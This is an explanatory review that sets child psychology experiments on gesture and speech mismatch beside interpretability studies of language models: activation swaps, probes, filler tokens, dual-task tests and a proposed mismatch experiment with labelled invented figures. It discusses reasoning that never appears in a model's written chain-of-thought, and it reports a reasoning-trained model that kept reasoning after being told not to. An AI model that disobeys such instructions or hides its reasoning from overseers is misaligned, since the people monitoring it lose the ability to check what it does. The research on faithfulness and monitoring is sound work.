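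When Claude processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the tool found "spider" in its activations, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps made the answer that fit the new word Claude Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer 70% of the time. Claude was evidently using these unstated words to reach its answers.

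Verbalizable directions account for only about 6% or 7% of the variation in a concept's representation. When the researchers asked Claude to think of something and name it, swapping only this part for another concept's put that concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else did so in only 5%. Most of the information in the activations therefore has little direct influence on what the model reports.

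The same tool shows that readable information isn't always the information a model uses. The researchers gave Claude passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and swapped the internal word "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer changed from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | The answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
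| Continue the passage | Claude still wrote fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Claude still noticed an inserted French sentence |

Across eight passages, the language's name was about equally readable in all four tasks, but Claude must have relied on some other representation of the language when it continued in Spanish. A researcher with only a reading tool might have wrongly concluded that Claude was using the name each time.

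In another experiment, Claude had to continue passages with lines of roughly equal length, which requires keeping track of how long the lines are. Claude did this well, but the tool detected no numbers in its activations, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the activations and Claude answered 46. When they replaced the forties in its activations with sixties, it answered 65.

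So asking a model a question can put information into a form that the model can report. This makes it harder to learn what a model was doing by asking it afterward. Asking children to gesture raises a similar problem, because it might give them ideas they didn't have before.

Writing out its reasoning also seems to make a model less dependent on these internal words. When the researchers suppressed the most active ones, Claude's performance on grade-school mathematics fell much less with a chain-of-thought than without one. They suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations, which fits the evidence that written steps can drive an answer.

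### Does a mismatch predict what a model will learn?

Children's mismatches matter largely because they help predict who will benefit from a lesson. For a model, the equivalent of a lesson would be a small amount of fine-tuning. None of the experiments in this section tested whether a mismatch predicts how much a model gains from such fine-tuning.

The closest result comes from the study of verbalizable directions, in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behavior also improved in the same situations without an interruption, though they hadn't trained that behavior. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" became readable in its activations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This is more like teaching children a gesture than observing the gestures they make on their own. The result shows that training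 what a model would say can change what it does, but not that an existing mismatch makes a model easier to teach.

Gekhman and colleagues' questions would suit a direct test. Some correct answers never appeared in 1,000 attempts, and the probe ranked some of these first and others low. Both groups would start from zero, as the children did in the 1988 study. Researchers could fine-tune the model on some of the facts that ranked first, then see which of the remaining facts it began to produce. Testing it on the facts used in training would be less informative, because a model can memorize something entirely new.

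The researchers would also have to match the two groups for how often the facts appear in ordinary text, since famous books and people may be easier to learn about anyway. They would then need to check whether the probe predicts learning better than the tiny probabilities the model already gives to the correct answers. If it did, that would be good evidence that the probe had found knowledge the model could learn to use. If the two groups improved equally, the probe might only be detecting a trace that the model can't turn into an answer.

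## Which human experiments can be run on models, and where does the comparison fail?

Researchers can adapt most experiments on gesture, self-explanation and thinking aloud to language models, and have already run several. Each adaptation needs its own control, because editing a model's text usually changes more than one thing.

| Human design | Model counterpart | Control it needs | Run or proposed? |
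|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing expression | Turn the reasoning off | A check that the model really stopped reasoning | Run |
| Meaningless substitutes | Replace the reasoning with dots or counting | Several kinds of filler, and a check that the answers keep their usual format | Run |
| Dictated content | Write a step into the reasoning and let the model continue | An equally odd edit that shouldn't matter, with no final answer left in the text | Run |
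| Disk switch | Put a detail in the reasoning, then make it false in a later task | A neutral detail of the same length | Proposed; researchers have tested its parts |
| Second simultaneous task | Give the model other work alongside the question | The same extra text, with an instruction to ignore it | Run for accuracy; proposed as a test of whether writing lightens the load |
| Separate blind coding of two channels | A judge codes the text and a probe reads the activations | Probe labels that don't come from the text | Partly run |
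| Observer controls | Have a different model explain the same answer | The same question and answer for both models | Run |
| Repeated testing during learning | Test copies of the model saved during training | Test problems that the training never used | Partly run |

### Controls for the designs already in use

People can talk silently to themselves, so psychologists sometimes give them a verbal task to occupy this inner speech. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give an example from Russian, which has two words for blue. Russian speakers are faster at telling these two blues apart, but not while doing a verbal task.

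Models can also reason when told not to. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to two versions of a model. The ordinary version complied, but the version trained to reason continued reasoning until the researchers intervened.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, including only models in which switching it off had demonstrably worked. The task was to count a long string of identical items. With reasoning on, the models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far they could count was zero. Dai and Fan argue that notes don't help here because "40 so far" can't be matched to a particular item when all the items look the same.

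Experiments with filler text should use several kinds, because the conclusion can depend on which kind is used. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tried 17 kinds in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, the kinds that hurt performance most without worked examples in the prompt helped most with ten examples. Lists of animals or colors cut another model's accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, apparently because it began writing long answers instead of short ones. In one test, filler helped even when the filler tokens had no access to the question, so the model can't have been using those tokens to work on it.

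When an experiment dictates the content of the reasoning, the main danger is leaving the answer in the text. Garcia found this problem with everyday reasoning as well as mathematics. Corrupting the step just before the stated answer left accuracy at 83%, compared with 82% for the intact text.

### Making a detail false

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, people who had gestured with one hand about the smallest disk did worse after the experimenters secretly swapped it for a heavy one. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Cooperrider, Wakefield and Goldin-Meadow (2015) repeated the experiment with 26 adults who gestured behind a screen that hid their hands from their own view. On the second attempt, people with unchanged disks needed an average of 8.9 fewer moves than on the first, and people with switched disks needed 1.4 more. So the effect doesn't depend on people seeing their own gestures.

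They also describe an earlier control in which people explained the solution by moving the real disks, and the switch did no harm. Those people were still explaining, so this control is better evidence that the gestures mattered than the version in which nobody explained anything.

A version of the experiment for models needs a detail that is irrelevant to one task but matters in the next. Suppose a model has to sort three deliveries by deadline. The prompt also includes the fact that the van holds 12 crates, which doesn't affect the order. The researcher inserts "The van holds 12 crates" into the model's reasoning and lets it finish. In the next message, the researcher changes the van's capacity to 8 crates and asks how many trips it needs to move 24. The right answer is 3, but a model that uses the old figure will get 2.

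In other runs, the inserted sentence is "The van is parked outside", or the next message says that the van still holds 12. The accuracies on the second task might look like this:

| Sentence in the reasoning | Van still holds 12 (invented) | Van now holds 8 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "The van holds 12 crates" | 96% | 78% |
| "The van is parked outside" | 95% | 90% |

cost of the detail = (96 − 78) − (95 − 90) = 13 points

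Changing the capacity does 5 points of harm whatever the reasoning contains, as the second row shows. The other 13 points come from having the old capacity in the reasoning. The neutral sentence is needed because irrelevant text can degrade answers by itself, as *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes.

Models make this kind of mistake. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports tests in which a variable's value changed many times. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. But the task has to be hard enough for the model being tested. On one version, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. The van problem would probably be too easy for a leading model unless there were many vans and many changes.

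The researcher should also try putting the extra sentence in the user's message instead of the reasoning. If performance drops by the same amount, repeating the old figure caused the drop, and it didn't matter that the repetition was part of the model's reasoning.

Blocking a model's access to earlier text is a counterpart to the screen that hid people's hands. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), researchers blocked later tokens from using the part of a conversation that introduced a value. Accuracy across eight models fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference. Blocking the sentence about the van would show whether its harmful effect depends on the model re-reading it.

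Deleting the old reasoning would be a worse test, because it can change how much the model writes next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was removed and about 3,600 when it was kept.

This design would test whether a detail in the reasoning affects a later answer. Researchers normally alter the reasoning and look only at the answer that follows it. By that test, the sentence about the van merely accompanies the answer, because it has no effect on the order of deliveries, but it could still drive the answer to the next question. The researcher also decides which runs contain the detail, whereas the people in the Tower of Hanoi experiment chose their own gestures.

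### Adding a second task

Psychologists used a second task to test whether gesturing frees working memory, and whether children whose gestures didn't match their speech were working harder. Researchers have given models second tasks too, but the results are harder to interpret.

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) mixed sums into sentences, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". Some sentences were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. People under mental load tend to read these as if they made sense. The researchers compared three conditions: the plain sentence, the sentence with sums to ignore, and the sentence with sums to solve.

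For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences in most of the sentence types tested. For the other four models, sums they were meant to ignore generally did as much harm as sums they had to solve. Without the middle condition, in which the sums were present but not solved, the researchers would have mistaken an effect of messy text for an effect of the second task.

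Experiments on models also need repeated runs. Dai and Fan had two models count while doing a second task. In single runs, one such task seemed to reduce how far the models could count by 36% and 28%. When they ran each condition five times, that task reduced the count no more than controls of the same length did. A different task, following a chain of pointers through a list, reduced how far Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 67% of normal in all five runs.

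Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five smaller models with three kinds of extra work:

| Main task | No extra task | Remember three words | Count a keyword | Do arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

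Remembering three words takes effort for a person, but a model still has them in its input. This may be why the words didn't hurt performance on the math problems, though it doesn't explain the drop on analogies. A model can also finish one task before starting the other. Emura and Sugawara's models solved the sums before answering the question, so they didn't do both tasks at once.

The design would be more useful if researchers varied the chain-of-thought too. If writing lightens a model's load as gesturing seems to lighten a person's, a second task should lower accuracy less when the model can write out its reasoning. The comparison would be:

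relief from writing = (drop without chain-of-thought) − (drop with chain-of-thought)

Even then, a positive result wouldn't prove that models have anything like working memory. The model might just use the written steps to keep the two tasks apart.

### A mismatch experiment, worked through

Children who expressed an idea in gesture but not in speech tended to learn more from a lesson. To run a similar test on a model, researchers need to code its text and activations separately, as the gesture researchers did with sound and picture.

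*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) comes close to running a human experiment on a model. Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find strings that a given function would turn into a given output. The model could work backward through the function or try one string after another. A second model classified the strategy from the written reasoning, and a probe predicted that classification from the first model's activations. After one kind of training, the probe did better than chance before the first model had written any reasoning.

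But the probe was trained on labels taken from the text, so it could only predict which strategy the text would show. The same limit applies to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), where probes classify each step as addition, subtraction or multiplication. To detect a strategy that is missing from the text, a probe needs labels from another source.

In one possible version of the experiment, with invented numbers throughout, researchers give a small model problems like the children's, such as 38 + 57 + 46 = __ + 46. The model often adds up the left side and answers 141. The correct answer is 95, which is easy to find by canceling the 46 on both sides. The researchers write 120 families of these problems, which differ in layout, wording and the size of the numbers.

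The first step is to code the text. For each family, the model solves 100 problems with a chain-of-thought. A judge reads the reasoning, with the final answer removed, and records whether it adds up the left side, cancels the repeated number or does something else. The judge never sees the activations, and people check a sample of its decisions. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) offers an alternative to this procedure, using tasks where software can match solutions to known strategies.

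**2. The researchers train a probe for the strategy.** In separate runs, they tell the model which strategy to use, in many wordings, and keep the runs whose answers show that it complied. The probe learns to distinguish the two strategies using activations at the end of the question, before the model writes any reasoning. The researchers then test the probe on wordings that weren't used in training.

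The probe must not be able to succeed by reading the answer. Canceling gives a smaller number than adding up the left side, so the researchers choose problems in which both strategies produce the same range of answers. Both strategies must also be equally common in every family. Even after Pang and Wang shuffled their labels within each function and test set, their probe scored 76% for one model, presumably because some functions made one strategy much more likely.

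**3. Compute the mismatch rate.** Suppose that in one family the text adds up the left side on 80 of the 100 problems, and on 24 of those the probe indicates canceling. The observed mismatch rate is 24 ÷ 80 = 30%. Some of these cases will be probe errors. If the probe is wrong 10% of the time when the strategy is known, and equally often in both directions, the true rate *t* satisfies:

0.30 = 0.90*t* + 0.10(1 − *t*), so *t* = 0.25

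The researchers should also have the model solve each problem many times. If canceling appears in the text on the second or third attempt, the model could already put the idea into words.

**4. Brief training.** For each family, the researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on 20 more problems from that family, with correct answers but no reasoning. Every copy gets the same amount of training. If they used a single copy, training on one family could improve performance on the others.

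**5. Measure the gains.** Each copy then solves 100 new problems from its own family. The simplest comparison uses families that started at the same accuracy:

| Families | Accuracy before (invented) | Accuracy after (invented) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mismatch rate | 20% | 52% | 32 points |
| Low mismatch rate | 20% | 38% | 18 points |

**6. Rule out simpler explanations.** Some families may have activations that are easier to read in general, and the model may also find those families easier to learn. The researchers therefore train a *control probe* on something that has nothing to do with the strategy, such as whether the first number is larger than the second. They then ask how well each measure predicts the gains in families that they set aside:

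| Measures used | Variation in gains explained (invented) |
|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 20% |
| Starting accuracy and control probe | 24% |
| Starting accuracy, control probe and mismatch rate | 37% |

A rise from 24% to 37% would be good evidence that mismatches predict learning, while a rise to only 25% would suggest that they add almost nothing. The comparison should also include the probability that the model originally assigned to the correct answer.

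A positive result still wouldn't show that the model had been using the unspoken strategy. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives an example of information that a model holds but doesn't use. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country containing a given city. The model never wrote the country's name, but the country could be read at the last token of the prompt with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onward. Yet replacing all the activations there with those from another question didn't change the answer. In the experiment with families, researchers could copy activations from a run that canceled into one that added, and see whether the answer changed from 141 to 95.

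Researchers could also save copies of the model during training and repeat the coding on each. Many children first expressed a wrong idea in both words and gestures, then went through a period of mismatch between the two, and finally expressed a correct idea in both. If models do the same, the probe should detect canceling before the text mentions it. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) tracked a probe for the correct digit through training, but a probe for the answer can't show when the strategy changed.

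A model can choose the better strategy more often without answering more accurately. The more single-solution problems Pang and Wang mixed in, the more often the model worked backward, but accuracy was highest with an even mix. When single-solution problems made up more than half, the model often chose the better strategy and then made mistakes in carrying it out.

### Where the comparison fails

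Children produce their own gestures, but an experimenter builds a probe and chooses what it should detect. The probe will then use any pattern that helps it do so. Merin found that every word that was varied in the question left a trace at the end of the prompt, even an irrelevant number or color name. A probe that seems to detect a strategy might therefore be detecting part of the question.

Probes can also miss information that is present. When Merin compared prompts that differed in only one digit, a probe could read that digit from the last token with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the four models tested. An ordinary probe, which read one prompt at a time, reached only 12% to 27%, compared with 10% for guessing. A probe's failure to find an idea is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

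This difference remains even with tools that turn activations into English. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a tool describes an activation after the computation has happened. A person thinking aloud reports what they are attending to at the time.

Gestures also affect the person who makes them, even when a screen hides the gestures from the listener. A probe only reads a model's internal activations, so it doesn't affect the model unless a researcher uses its results to change something. A probe can therefore stand in for gesture in studies of mismatches between gesture and speech, but not in experiments on whether gesturing changes thinking.

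A model re-reads its exact words, mistakes included, while a person may remember only the gist of what they said a minute ago. Altering a model's reasoning is therefore more like altering someone's notes than interrupting their speech.

People also depend less on words than models depend on text. Xie and Alanwar cite research on people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage, who could still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. A standard language model has to write something when a task is too long for one run of the network, so we can infer little from this finding about whether a model can do without its chain-of-thought.

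Training can also shape the text. Pang and Wang rewarded their model only for correct answers, yet the strategies in its reasoning changed. Lessons change how children talk too, but a child in a gesture study hasn't been adjusted thousands of times toward whatever explanations came before a reward. A model's text may have a certain form because that form helped it answer, or because the form appeared alongside something else that helped.

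Models' reasoning also tends to be tidier than people's. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's output with 630 remarks by ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. The model's output was longer, more coherent and less varied. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a full solution.

This comparison is indirect, because the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to imitate a student instead of recording the reasoning it would write to solve the problems itself. But it suggests caution when applying coding schemes designed for people to models. Psychologists can learn something from a student's hesitations and unfinished sentences, but a model's text may contain few of them even when the model is likely to be wrong.

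A thousand runs of one model also differ statistically from a thousand people, because the runs all come from the same weights. They can give a precise estimate for that model and prompt while revealing little about other models or prompts. For example, Dai and Fan found that one leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs. Researchers need to vary both the models and the prompts before drawing general conclusions.

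### Where models are better subjects

Researchers can routinely return a model to an earlier point in its reasoning and see what else might have happened, but a psychologist can't return a child to the moment before an explanation. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports restarting a small model four times from each of 379 points where it had a correct answer partway through its reasoning. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the answer.

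The original reasoning had gone on to a wrong answer from 12 of the points. New continuations from those points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points. A single recording couldn't have shown that the original failures reflected unstable answers rather than just bad luck.

A researcher can also change one word in a model's reasoning and keep everything before it identical, whereas preventing a person from moving their hands affects more than their gestures. The edit can produce odd text, but the researcher knows exactly what changed. Repeated testing also leaves a saved copy of a model unchanged, while asking a child to explain the same kind of problem ten times may teach the child something.

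Finally, researchers can record everything the network computes. Brauer and colleagues used such recordings to see where a calculation went wrong. They had DeepSeek V3 add two numbers it had to recall, such as two atomic numbers, while writing only dots. Both numbers appeared in its activations whether or not it answered correctly, but when it answered wrongly, their sum did not appear. The model had recalled the numbers but hadn't added them, which neither the dots nor the wrong answer could have shown.

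These advantages depend on access. People outside the company that runs a commercial model usually can't see its activations or control every source of randomness. Dai and Fan tested such models through the companies' services and found that a single measurement of how far a model could count sometimes differed from the others by 20% to 30%. Researchers generally need a model they can run themselves to get exact reruns and full recordings.
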